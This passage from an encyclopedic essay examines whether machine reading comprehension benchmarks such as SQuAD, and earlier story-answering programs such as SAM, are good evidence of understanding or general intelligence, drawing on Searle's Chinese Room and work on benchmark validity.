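# Reading comprehension benchmarks as evidence of progress toward general intelligence

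## What the tests are and what is inferred from them

A reading comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of texts and questions with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare computer systems. A system answers a question about a passage and earns credit if its answer matches the known one. Test makers often also report a human baseline, the score of people on the same questions. Researchers have tested machines this way since the 1970s, when they wrote programs that answered questions about short stories.

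People have often taken good scores on such tests as signs of progress toward general intelligence, the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. An artificial system with that ability at human level would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Teachers reason similarly when they assume that a pupil who reads well can learn most other things. People disagree about whether this reasoning applies to machines.

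### The inference in use

In 2024 the journal *Nature* ran the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The article reported that systems such as ChatGPT nearly matched or exceeded people in reading comprehension, image classification and competition-level mathematics. Its source was the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). One chart in the survey compares machines with people on nine tasks. The Index team chose one benchmark for each task and plotted each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline. For "basic-level reading comprehension" the benchmark was SQuAD 1.1, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and Stanford HAI reported that machines first exceeded the human baseline in 2017.

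Stanford HAI's own summary was more careful than the headline. In it, AI was ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others, including competition-level mathematics and planning. The claim about reading grew broader as people relabelled the result, without any new experiment. A score on SQuAD 1.1 became "basic-level reading comprehension" in the chart, then "reading comprehension" in *Nature*'s text, and finally one of the "basic tasks" in the headline.

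The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, replied two weeks later. Her objection was that beating people on a benchmark that carries the name of a general ability is different from beating them at the ability. She gave four reasons why a score can mislead:

- The test questions and answers may have been in the system's training data, a problem known as contamination. Outsiders often cannot check, because companies such as OpenAI do not disclose what they trained their most advanced models on.
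- The system may have trained on many similar items and may be assembling its answers from those, without any more general reasoning.
- The system may be using accidental patterns in the test. One skin cancer classifier relied partly on whether a photograph showed a ruler, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.
- Scores may not go with performance in the real world in the way they do for people.

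Mitchell did not deny the progress, which she called astounding. Her quarrel was with the step from the benchmark to the ability.

The wider claim has since become bolder. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, also published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarised their argument as three tiers of evidence: basic literacy and adequate conversation, then olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, then revolutionary scientific discoveries. On this account, today's leading language models meet the lower two. Reading is only one piece of evidence among several, but the argument still depends on each piece being good evidence of the ability in question.

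### The four formats

Most reading tests use one of four answer formats. A story from MCTest, a collection of about 600 short stories written by paid online workers, can illustrate all four. A princess climbs out of the window of a high tower and down the south wall while her mother sleeps. She wanders a good way and finally enters a forest with no electric poles. The example items below are invented, but the datasets in the last column are real.

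| Format | Example item | Correct answer | A dataset that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing word (a "cloze" item) | The princess left while her ____ was asleep. | mother | CNN/Daily Mail |
| Mark a span of the text | Where did the princess go in the end? | the words "the forest" | SQuAD |
| Multiple choice | How did she get down? (a) by the stairs, (b) down the wall, (c) on a rope | (b) | MCTest |
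| Free answer | Why did she leave at that moment? | Any wording of: her mother was asleep and could not stop her | NarrativeQA |

Cost and ease of marking explain much of the choice between question formats. Each question in the CNN/Daily Mail test is a bullet point from the summary accompanying a news article, with one name blanked out, so hundreds of thousands of questions could be produced without anyone having to write them. A program can mark cloze, span and multiple-choice answers instantly. Free answers are closer to how people show that they have understood something, but they are harder to mark because two correct answers may share hardly any words.

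A narrow format also makes guessing easier. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, point out that selecting a span of the passage is in effect multiple choice with around a hundred options, and far fewer if a system can tell what type of answer the question needs. If a question begins "What year" and the passage contains only one year, a system can find the answer without using the rest of the question.

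### What comprehension involves

Questions in the same format can require different amounts of understanding, so judging how much a question requires takes an account of how people read. Psychologists have a well-developed account, the construction–integration model, which *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) applied to tests for machines.

In this model a reader builds three representations of a text. The surface structure is the text's exact words, phrases and grammar. The reader uses it to form the textbase, a set of propositions (the separate things the text states) with local links between them, such as which person "she" refers to or which event caused another. Finally the reader builds a situation model, a coherent picture of what the text describes, including time, place, cause, people's intentions and the objects involved. This picture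 also draws on what the reader already knew. Throughout the process, readers go back and revise propositions in light of the ones around them.

Sugawara and colleagues wrote a question about the princess for each level. Answering "Who climbed out of the castle?" takes little more than finding the subject of one sentence. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" is a question about the textbase, since the reader must connect "she" with the princess and recognise that climbing out of a window was an escape. Their last question is what would have happened if the mother had not been asleep. The story doesn't give the answer, that the princess would soon have been caught, so the reader has to imagine the same scene with the mother awake.

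Sugawara and colleagues themselves noticed a flaw in the escape question. Because it begins with "where", a system might find the forest just by looking for a place in the passage. So a system can answer a question meant to test one level of comprehension by using a lower one. They judged that most datasets of the time hardly tested comprehension at the level of the situation model. They use the levels as a guide to what a test should cover, and do not require machines to read the way people do.

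Research on human readers also counts against treating comprehension as one quantity. Paritosh and Marcus (2016), in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, cite a list of nine skills that Davis drew up in 1944, from knowing word meanings to working out a writer's purpose, and later research that also found comprehension to consist of many distinct skills. A single percentage score doesn't show which of these skills a system has.

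### Three steps from a score to general intelligence

Treating a reading score as evidence of general intelligence requires three steps: from the score to the skill the test is meant to measure, from that skill to language understanding in general, and from language understanding to general intelligence. Language understanding here means grasping what a text says and implies, as shown by using it correctly beyond the test. Each step can fail separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its framework. In its example, a high score on a mathematics benchmark might show that a system can solve the problems on mathematics tests or that it has a broader ability to reason, and the second claim needs more evidence.

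Inferring skill from a score fails when a system finds the answers in a way the test makers did not foresee. A dataset artefact is an unintended regularity that gives away answers, such as a passage containing only one year when the question asks for a year. A shortcut is a learned rule that exploits an artefact and fails where the artefact is absent. Artefacts can be very common. Gardner and colleagues report that a 2016 analysis by Chen and others found that a system could solve 97% of the answerable questions in the CNN/Daily Mail test from superficial clues, such as overlapping words.

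The standard illustration of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a German horse who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. A commission in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, which grew out of a 2025 lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, retells the story because studies of AI benchmarks so seldom include controls like Pfungst's; nearly all report only accuracy.

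Her own group did look further, using visual puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. When recent reasoning models produced the right grid, they also stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, against about 90% for people. This gap is not conclusive, because a model may not have used the rule it stated. But it suggests that strong recent systems, like the weak ones of a decade ago, can reach right answers without the right reasons.

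Psychologists discuss these problems under the heading of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Sugawara and colleagues use a standard division of construct validity into six aspects, and argue that the one most in need of attention is whether test takers reach their answers by the intended process. They found that most reading datasets offered no way to check this. Benchmarks for other abilities have similar problems. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few offered a rigorous evaluation. The Oxford Internet Institute, where part of the team works, gave the example of medical exams: a model that passes one may get credit for a doctor's expertise, although exams are a small part of what doctors do.

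Even a system that answers the questions by reading the passage as intended may have only a small part of the skill of understanding language. Gardner and colleagues observed that most datasets of the time tested whether a system could work out who did what to whom within a single sentence. Understanding a text also involves following people and things through a whole paragraph and seeing what the text implies. A reader who learns that Bill loves Mary, and that Mary has cancer, knows that Bill will be sad. Readers can also tell whether a text is meant to inform or to persuade, and whether it succeeds, which hardly any dataset tested. Sugawara and colleagues also cite a 2019 finding that models that had learned one language task, such as reading comprehension, struggled to transfer the ability to others.

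Even complete language understanding might leave a system short of general intelligence. A system could understand everything in an engine repair manual and still be unable to plan a repair or cope with an engine unlike any in the manual. In the survey behind the *Nature* headline, machines scored above the human baseline on two tests of English and below it on planning. This hints at such a gap but doesn't settle the matter, because a high score on those tests might not have meant understanding. For similar reasons, a 2025 definition of AGI includes reading as only one of many parts.

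### The case for the inference

The boldest argument for using reading as a test of general intelligence is that only a system with general intelligence could do it fully. Computer scientists informally call such a problem "AI-complete". Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems, a family of computational problems in which a fast method for solving any one would yield a fast method for all the others. Language understanding has long been a leading candidate, because texts can be about anything and writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know. A reader may need to know something about money or shame to see why a character in a novel lied, or what heat does to an egg to follow a recipe. A machine that could handle every text would therefore need roughly the knowledge and reasoning of a person.

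The argument is an attractive analogy rather than a theorem, because complexity theory deals with exactly defined problems and "understand this text" has no exact definition. Some entries on the list of supposedly AI-complete problems also now look doubtful. Machine translation used to be on it, and large language models now translate, so either those models have general intelligence or useful translation never required it. The claim was also about the full problem. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied hand-written rules in a narrow field, could handle restricted versions of AI-complete problems but failed when something unexpected came up. A benchmark with a fixed set of passages and questions is also a restricted version.

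Gardner and colleagues make a more modest case for testing by questions, starting from the postulate that an entity understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. Linguists have devised many notations for parts of a text's meaning, such as its grammar or the roles of the people in it, but none captures the full meaning of even one paragraph. Questions in ordinary language can cover any part of the meaning, so a tester who suspects that a system has missed something can ask about it. A weakness of the postulate is that some questions about a passage need facts from outside it. If a text mentions a country but not its population, a question about the population is partly a test of geography. Gardner and colleagues want to exclude such questions but admit that the boundary between reading and other abilities is fuzzy.

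Paritosh and Marcus find it hard to imagine an adequate general AI that could not comprehend text with at least the breadth and sophistication of an average person. For example, they say an adequate system given a new spy thriller, with no study notes online, should be able to tell who leaked the secrets, why the hero flew to Moscow and whether the director of the CIA was good or evil.

They also argue that reading would help produce general intelligence as well as reveal it. A machine that comprehended as people do could learn far more from Wikipedia and the daily news than the systems of 2016 did, and could combine medical and scientific information on a large scale. This gives even someone who doubts that any particular score proves much a reason to care about progress in reading.

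Paritosh and Marcus also saw that no existing test came near this standard, and they proposed a game for generating a better one. A reader and a judge have a document, and a guesser does not. In each round the reader or the guesser poses a question, both of them answer it, and the judge tries to tell from the unsigned answers which of the two has the document. The question and answers then go up on a shared board, where the guesser can learn from them, so the reader has to keep finding questions that the board does not yet answer. The game ends when no new question helps the judge tell the two apart. At that point, knowing the board is about as good as having read the document, and the questions on it make up the test. No other procedure in this literature comes as close to turning "arbitrary questions" into a finite list.

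### Necessary and sufficient conditions

These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. Gardner and colleagues treat the ability to answer arbitrary questions as sufficient for understanding, so a system that could answer any question would understand. They say explicitly that this ability is not necessary, since there are other ways to show understanding. Paritosh and Marcus treat comprehension as necessary for general AI, so a system without it could not be a general AI. Neither claim implies that a system that understands is a general AI. Only the claim of AI-completeness would imply that, and it is the least secure of the three.

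Benchmarks also fall short of the condition that Gardner and colleagues set. Their postulate concerns arbitrary questions, whereas a benchmark has a fixed list, often with a narrow range of question types. Passing a benchmark therefore does not guarantee understanding, but it can be evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a system without understanding would also pass, which benchmark reports seldom include.

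Some invented numbers make this concrete. Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 200 understand what they read, so that the probability for any one of them before the test is 20%. A system that understands passes 95% of the time. Call the pass rate of the others *f*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system which has passed does understand is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × *f*).

The table compares a test with few artefacts, where *f* is 5%, with one where artefacts let 60% of the other systems through.

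| Invented test | Systems with understanding that pass | Other systems that pass | Probability of understanding after a pass | Probability of understanding after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few artefacts (*f* = 5%) | 190 of 200 | 40 of 800 | about 83% | about 1% |
| Many artefacts (*f* = 60%) | 190 of 200 | 480 of 800 | about 28% | about 3% |

On the test with few artefacts, a pass raises the probability that a system understands from 20% to about 83%. On the other test, a pass raises it only to about 28%, even though systems that understand do equally well on both. For a pass to make understanding more likely than not, *f* has to be below about 24%. Failure is strong evidence against understanding on both tests, because a system that understands seldom fails either. Critics and enthusiasts can therefore both have a point about the same benchmark, because even a bad test of reading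 can show that a system cannot read.

Passing several tests is better evidence than passing one, but only if the tests have different weaknesses. Three passes on separate tests with *f* at 60% would bring the probability of understanding to about 50%, provided that a lucky pass on one test did not make a lucky pass on the next more likely. If the same shortcut works on all three, the second and third passes add very little. Connecting understanding with general intelligence would require a further estimate, with its own uncertainty.

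Test makers can try to lower *f*. Gardner and colleagues describe several methods. The simplest is to write pairs of questions that differ by one word, such as "Which city would have more trees?" and "Which city would have fewer trees?" A system that picks its city by some accidental cue will give the same answer to both and get one wrong. Another method is to include questions that the passage does not answer, so that a system that always gives an answer will get some wrong. Neither method is guaranteed to work. Researchers built "multi-hop" tests to force systems to combine facts from separate passages, but in 2019 two teams found that shortcuts worked on those tests too.

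## The story programs of the 1970s and Searle's Chinese Room

In the mid-1970s a group at Yale University, built around the computer scientist Roger Schank and the social psychologist Robert Abelson, wrote programs that read short stories and answered questions about them. The group treated the printed answers as evidence that a program had understood a story. It had no benchmark in today's sense, with a fixed set of questions, a score and a human baseline. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used this work as his example when he argued that a computer could give all the right answers and still understand nothing.

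### How SAM answered questions

The best known of the programs was SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism. People leave most events out of a story because they expect the listener to fill them in, and the Yale group wanted a program that could fill them in too. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced the script for this purpose. A script is a stored description of an everyday situation, such as eating in a restaurant. It lists who takes part, what usually happens and in what order, and how each event makes the next possible. For unfamiliar situations, the paper proposed a different kind of knowledge, called plans.

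SAM processed a story in four steps:

1. It translated each sentence into a notation for meaning in which different wordings of an event looked alike. "John went into Leone's" and "John walked into Leone's" both became a person moving himself into a restaurant.
2. It compared the result with the patterns in its scripts. Someone entering a restaurant called up the restaurant script.
3. It matched later sentences to later events in the script and filled in the events between them. It also filled in missing details with default values, so that a waiter brought the bill unless the story gave that job to someone else.
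4. It stored the whole sequence as a causal chain, in which each state makes an action possible and each action produces a new state. SAM answered questions from this chain and from the script.

Wendy Lehnert, who worked on SAM's question answering as a graduate student, described it in *What Makes SAM Run?* (1975). In one story, a hostess seats John and gives him a menu, he orders lobster, the service is quick, and he leaves a large tip and goes. The story doesn't mention eating or paying, but SAM answered that John ate lobster and paid the bill. When asked whether John enjoyed the lobster, it answered "Probably".

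Some of the answers needed more than a lookup. Asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, SAM replied that the hostess did. A bare "no" or a reply about what the waiter did bring would also have been correct. Lehnert's rule for choosing between such replies was to focus on the part of the question that the script leaves open. In the script the customer always gets a menu, but the person who hands it over can vary, so the answer should say who did. SAM answered many "why" questions using a list of goals attached to the script. Getting a menu comes before ordering, so SAM answered that the hostess gave John a menu "so John could order".

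### The burned hamburger

Searle's example was a story about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people answer that he didn't. In a companion story, the man is very pleased with his hamburger, leaves a large tip and pays. People answer that he ate it, although neither story states whether he did.

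A script can support both answers because it has more than one path. Besides the normal course of a meal, SAM's restaurant script contained paths for common obstacles to the customer's goal, such as a full restaurant or a dish that has run out. The table shows how the method would apply to Searle's two stories.

| Event in the script | Burned hamburger | Pleasing hamburger |
|---|---|---|
| Customer enters | stated | stated |
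| Customer sits down | filled in | filled in |
| Customer orders | stated | stated |
| Food arrives | stated, with the food burned | stated, with the customer pleased |
| Customer eats | left out, because the story follows the path for bad food | filled in |
| Customer pays and tips | ruled out by the story | stated |
| Customer leaves | stated | stated |

SAM handled a story much like the one about the burned hamburger. In SAM's story, John asks for a hot dog, learns there are none, orders a hamburger, gets a burned one and leaves. SAM answered that John did not eat the hamburger because it was overdone, and that he did not pay because he was angry and left.

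Answers like these made a strong impression. Lehnert generalized from such work in *Human and Computational Question Answering* (1977), calling the ability to answer questions about a text "the strongest possible demonstration of text comprehension". There is some support for her claim, because a program that only looked for matching words could not have answered that John ate the lobster, which is never stated in the story. But the Yale programmers had simplified their scripts partly so that SAM could handle particular stories that interested them. Right answers about those stories were weak evidence of how SAM would do on stories that other people chose.

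### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked the inference that Lehnert had stated plainly, though he worked from a 1977 book by Schank and Abelson rather than from her paper. He wrote that enthusiasts made two claims about a program that answers questions as people do: that the machine literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand stories. He called this position "strong AI" and had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

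Searle added in a note that he was not attributing the two claims to Schank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a modest definition that Schank gave in 1978, under which SAM understood a story if it could build a linked causal chain representing what took place. SAM could do that. By 2015, Schank held that no computer understands what people tell it.

To test the stronger claims, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese and sits locked in a room while people outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program and the symbols he hands back answers. Searle doesn't know any of these names. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules,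 and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those equally well. He knows that the English story is about a hamburger, while the Chinese one is a string of squiggles to him. If his answers are equally good but he understands only one of the stories, then understanding cannot consist of giving good answers.

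Searle concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing, since it has nothing more than he has in the room. He meant zero understanding, not partial understanding like his own grasp of German. He was more careful about the claim that the program explains human understanding. He argued that the room shows running a program is not enough for understanding. He admitted that he had not disproved the idea that people also understand by manipulating symbols, but he said nobody had given a reason to believe it.

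The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the core of the argument in three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle explains the result by arguing that a program deals only with the form of symbols (their syntax), while understanding requires that the symbols mean something (semantics). He compares a program that simulates understanding to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet. He accepts that machines can think, since in his view brains are machines and think because of their biological powers. Whether some other material could have the same powers is, he says, an empirical question, but he argues that running the right program would not supply them.

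### The systems reply

One obvious objection concerns the word "system" in the first line. The man is only one part of what runs the program, along with the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. According to the systems reply, the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system does, much as a brain can understand English although no single neuron in it does.

Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, yet he still has no idea that the Chinese story mentions a hamburger. Searle also objected that supporters of the reply assume what they need to prove. They credit the system with understanding only because it gives the right answers, but the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

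Ned Block, Daniel Dennett, Jack Copeland and many other philosophers have nevertheless defended versions of the systems reply. Copeland thinks Searle makes a mistake about parts and wholes, because a process inside a man's head might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, just as processes in our brains work out where a ball will land even though we can't do the mathematics. David Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be about Searle. If there is understanding behind them, Cole argues, it belongs to a separate mind that the running program has created, and we can't infer anything about that mind from Searle's ignorance of Chinese. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, by contrast, thinks Searle's argument defeats the systems reply, and the physicist Roger Penrose finds the idea of a disembodied understanding very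 implausible.

The dispute is unresolved. The systems reply identifies a gap in Searle's argument, because the whole system might understand even if the man does not. But it gives no independent reason to think that the system does understand, so it will convince only readers who already think that the right kind of processing is enough for understanding.

### The robot reply

Supporters of the robot reply accept that the room does not understand, but propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms so that it can deal with hamburgers directly. They argue that people know what hamburgers are because they have seen and eaten them, or have learned about them from other things they have seen and eaten. The robot's symbols could likewise get their meaning from their connections with things in the world.

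Searle noted that the robot reply gives up the idea that understanding is only manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands back move its arms, but he doesn't know that. He has more symbols to match but still doesn't understand them.

Many philosophers sympathize with some form of the robot reply. Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that Searle had ruled out only one kind of link between symbols and the world, a man sitting in a robot's head, and that other kinds might work. Fodor later moved away from this version of his reply. Tim Crane also thinks the symbols might begin to have meaning if the outside world could affect the room, and he accepts Searle's point that thinking would then be more than symbol manipulation. Harnad came to believe that even a robot whose symbols were well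 connected to the world would lack the feeling of understanding.

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, of whom about 1,030 answered a question on the Chinese Room. Some 67% said that the room does not understand, 18% said that it does, and the rest gave other answers. The 67% may include philosophers who reject Searle's argument, since anyone who accepts the robot reply also denies that the room understands. In the same survey, more respondents accepted (39%) than rejected (27%) the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. A system might have consciousness without understanding, or the reverse, but the figures suggest that many philosophers who deny that the room understands do not rule out understanding in all machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that there is still no consensus on whether Searle's argument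 is sound.

### Behaviour as evidence

Another objection, which bears directly on testing by questions, is that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, and should judge computers the same way. Searle replied that his argument was about what understanding is, not how we find out who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this reply may dismiss the objection too quickly. If a system without understanding could match a person in every situation, no test could reveal the difference, and it would be hard to see how natural selection could have favoured creatures that understand over creatures that only behave as if they do.

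Searle accepted that if a robot acted just like a person, it would be rational to think it had a mind, so long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we should drop that belief if we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. On this view, right answers are evidence of understanding, but knowing how a system works can cancel that evidence.

Searle's argument resembles the lesson of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, and the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt have drawn the comparison. But Hans got the answers wrong when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst changed the conditions, whereas no change in the questions produces a wrong answer in Searle's room, because Searle stipulated that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Simon and Eisenstadt accept that Searle refuted the claim that any program with good enough answers must understand.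 They think he left open whether some program could understand, and they believe existing programs already showed that one could.

### Language models and the octopus

The Yale programmers wrote SAM's scripts by hand, so its few sentences about restaurants could rarely surprise them. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text and can write at length about almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that ChatGPT readily explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". In 2024 ChatGPT also said that it understood English, then agreed under further questioning that Searle's argument applied to it. Both statements are weak evidence, because a system trained on text that includes debates about Searle could produce either one.

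If Searle's argument works, it also works against language models, because a person could carry out a model's arithmetic by hand without learning what any of the words meant. Some philosophers had expected networks of simple connected units, which include language models, to escape the argument. Andy Clark wrote in 1991 that Searle was right that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, but wrong about such networks. Clark thought that a brain's flexible fine structure is what matters, and that a network can share this structure but a set of hand-written rules cannot.

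In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for comments, it can reply acceptably with the kind of praise it has seen before. But when she writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice.

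Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks or sounds, and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. A system trained on form alone is given only one side of this relation, so they conclude that it cannot learn the relation from any amount of text.

Searle assumes perfect answers and denies that they show understanding, whereas Bender and Koller expect the answers to go wrong when a situation is new enough, which a test could check. Their example now looks weak as a forecast, since current language models can give sensible advice about bears. However, the octopus learned from only two people's messages, while the models have trained on a great deal of writing about bears. Many current systems also train on images, so they no longer learn from linguistic form alone. Still, text has turned out to carry far more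 usable information about the world than the octopus story suggests.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the definition of meaning in a 2022 paper, *Meaning without reference in large language models*. In their view, much of a concept's meaning lies in its role, or how it relates to other concepts. This is an old idea in philosophy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia counts Schank's approach as a version of it. Its example is a computer state that represents a kiwi because of its links to "bird" and "flightless". If meaning works like this, a system could learn much of it from text, because text is full of such relations.

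Philosophers who tie meaning to causal contact with the world would answer that a network of concepts could have the right structure without being about anything. Many people know what a kiwi is without having encountered one, but they have encountered other birds. The disagreement is therefore about whether a network of concepts needs contact with the world at any point, and at how many. Piantadosi and Hill themselves hold that a model's grasp of meaning cannot be inferred from its design or training data, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Reading scores do not measure those relations, and better answers from a language model will not settle the disagreement.

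### Two kinds of objection to SAM

Searle argues that right answers do not show that a system understands in the strong sense, where the words mean something to the system itself. His argument does not address whether right answers are evidence of what a system can do. With good enough rules, the room could translate a contract or follow a recipe written in Chinese. If general intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones, a room that did well on all of them would have it. Someone can therefore accept Searle's argument and still agree with Chen and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that AI has reached human-level intelligence, as long as that claim is about performance.

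SAM's performance was another reason for doubt. By late 1975 it had regular scripts for three situations: riding a bus, riding a subway and eating in a restaurant. The restaurant script could not explain why John walked to the restaurant or why he ordered a hamburger, and Lehnert wrote that the group could say little about such questions until it had developed other knowledge structures. Unusual events were even harder to handle. If John's chair collapses and he breaks his wrist, a reader sees at once why he sues the restaurant, but a program needs some way to connect the two events. It also needs the information that smoke is normal from an open barbecue in a steak house but not from a wall. Lehnert described these problems as far from resolved.

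Such failures are an empirical objection that a better program could overcome. A tester could measure progress by asking the program about stories its programmers had not seen. That progress would not weaken Searle's argument, because he had already assumed a program that answers flawlessly.

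## The SQuAD test and the claim of human-level reading in 2018

The Yale group judged SAM on stories that suited it. By the 2010s, researchers usually scored a system on thousands of new questions written by people not involved with it. The best-known such collection is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). In January 2018, Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba announced that their systems had matched or beaten people on SQuAD, and several news outlets reported that computers could now read better than humans.

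### Building the dataset

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* to provide a large set of questions written by people. MCTest was written by people but had only 2,640 questions. CNN/Daily Mail had more than a million, but a program had generated them.

The team drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest on a measure based on links between articles. They split these into 23,215 paragraphs, leaving out any shorter than 500 characters. They used 80% of the articles for training systems and 10% for development, and kept the other 10% private as the test set.

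They then paid online workers in the United States and Canada $9 an hour to write up to five questions about each paragraph, at four minutes per paragraph. The workers had the paragraph on the screen and highlighted the shortest piece of it that answered each question, so every answer is a span, a continuous stretch of the text. For example, one paragraph states that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The workers wrote 107,785 questions in total.

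Because the workers wrote their questions while looking at the answers, they could easily repeat the paragraph's wording. The team tried to prevent this by telling workers to use their own words and disabling copy and paste. The team then examined 192 questions by hand and found that every one differed in some way from the sentence containing its answer. The grammar differed in 64% of them, and 33% used a synonym. Only 14% required the reader to combine several sentences.

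The team's first system was a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that weighed clues such as how many words a sentence shared with the question. It picked the right sentence 79% of the time but the exact answer only about 40% of the time. It did worse when the question's grammar differed more from that of the answer sentence, while people did equally well throughout. The team suggested using this comparison to check whether a system was generalising in the right way, but the later headlines relied only on the overall score.

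### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two scoring rules, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 if the system's answer is identical to a known answer, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the system's words that are in the known answer) with recall (the share of the known answer's words that the system gave):

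F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the known answer is "Denver Broncos" and the system answers "the Denver Broncos team". Scoring ignores "the", which leaves three words. Two of them are right, so precision is 2/3. The answer includes both words of the known answer, so recall is 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, although exact match is 0.

| System's answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
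|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver Broncos | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the Denver Broncos team | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Denver | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Carolina Panthers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a question has several known answers, the system gets the highest score its answer earns against any of them. The final scores are averages over all questions, usually out of 100.

Each scoring rule has a weakness. Exact match gives no credit for some acceptable answers, such as "the Denver Broncos team". F1 can give partial credit for wrong answers, such as a score of 0.5 for "four interceptions" when the right answer is "seven interceptions".

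### The human baseline

To estimate how well people do, Rajpurkar and colleagues had other workers answer the development and test questions, so that each question had at least three answers. They treated the second answer as the human attempt and scored it against the others. On the first version of SQuAD, people scored 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for F1. For version 1.1, which Microsoft and Alibaba used, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives human scores of 82.304 and 91.221.

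Most of the mismatches were about where an answer should begin and end. If the second worker highlighted "movement of the monsoon trough" and two others highlighted "monsoon trough", the second worker would get 0 for exact match and 0.67 for F1. A system that gave the same longer phrase would get full marks, because its answer is compared with all three workers' answers, including the second's. A system also trains on tens of thousands of these answers and can learn where workers usually begin and end them, whereas a worker has only the instructions.

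Some mismatches came from vague questions. *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament. One worker answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building", and this disagreement lowered the human score.

The workers also had little reason to take care. They earned $9 an hour, and the recommended pace was five questions in two minutes, which works out to 24 seconds and 6 cents an answer. The baseline therefore measures how often one hurried worker agrees with others, and careful readers would probably do better. A later audit of "superhuman" scores found problems with human baselines on other language tests too.

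The human score on SQuAD depends heavily on how it is measured. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a similar dataset of news articles, measured human F1 on SQuAD in a different way and got 80.7, about ten points below the official figure for version 1.1. Because the human baseline can vary this much, a system's lead of less than one point is very weak evidence that it reads better than people.

### The announcements of January 2018

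F1 scores on SQuAD rose quickly, from 51 in the original paper to about 78 by late 2016 and 85 by mid-2017. Rajpurkar and colleagues had expected the rest of the gap with human performance to be harder to close.

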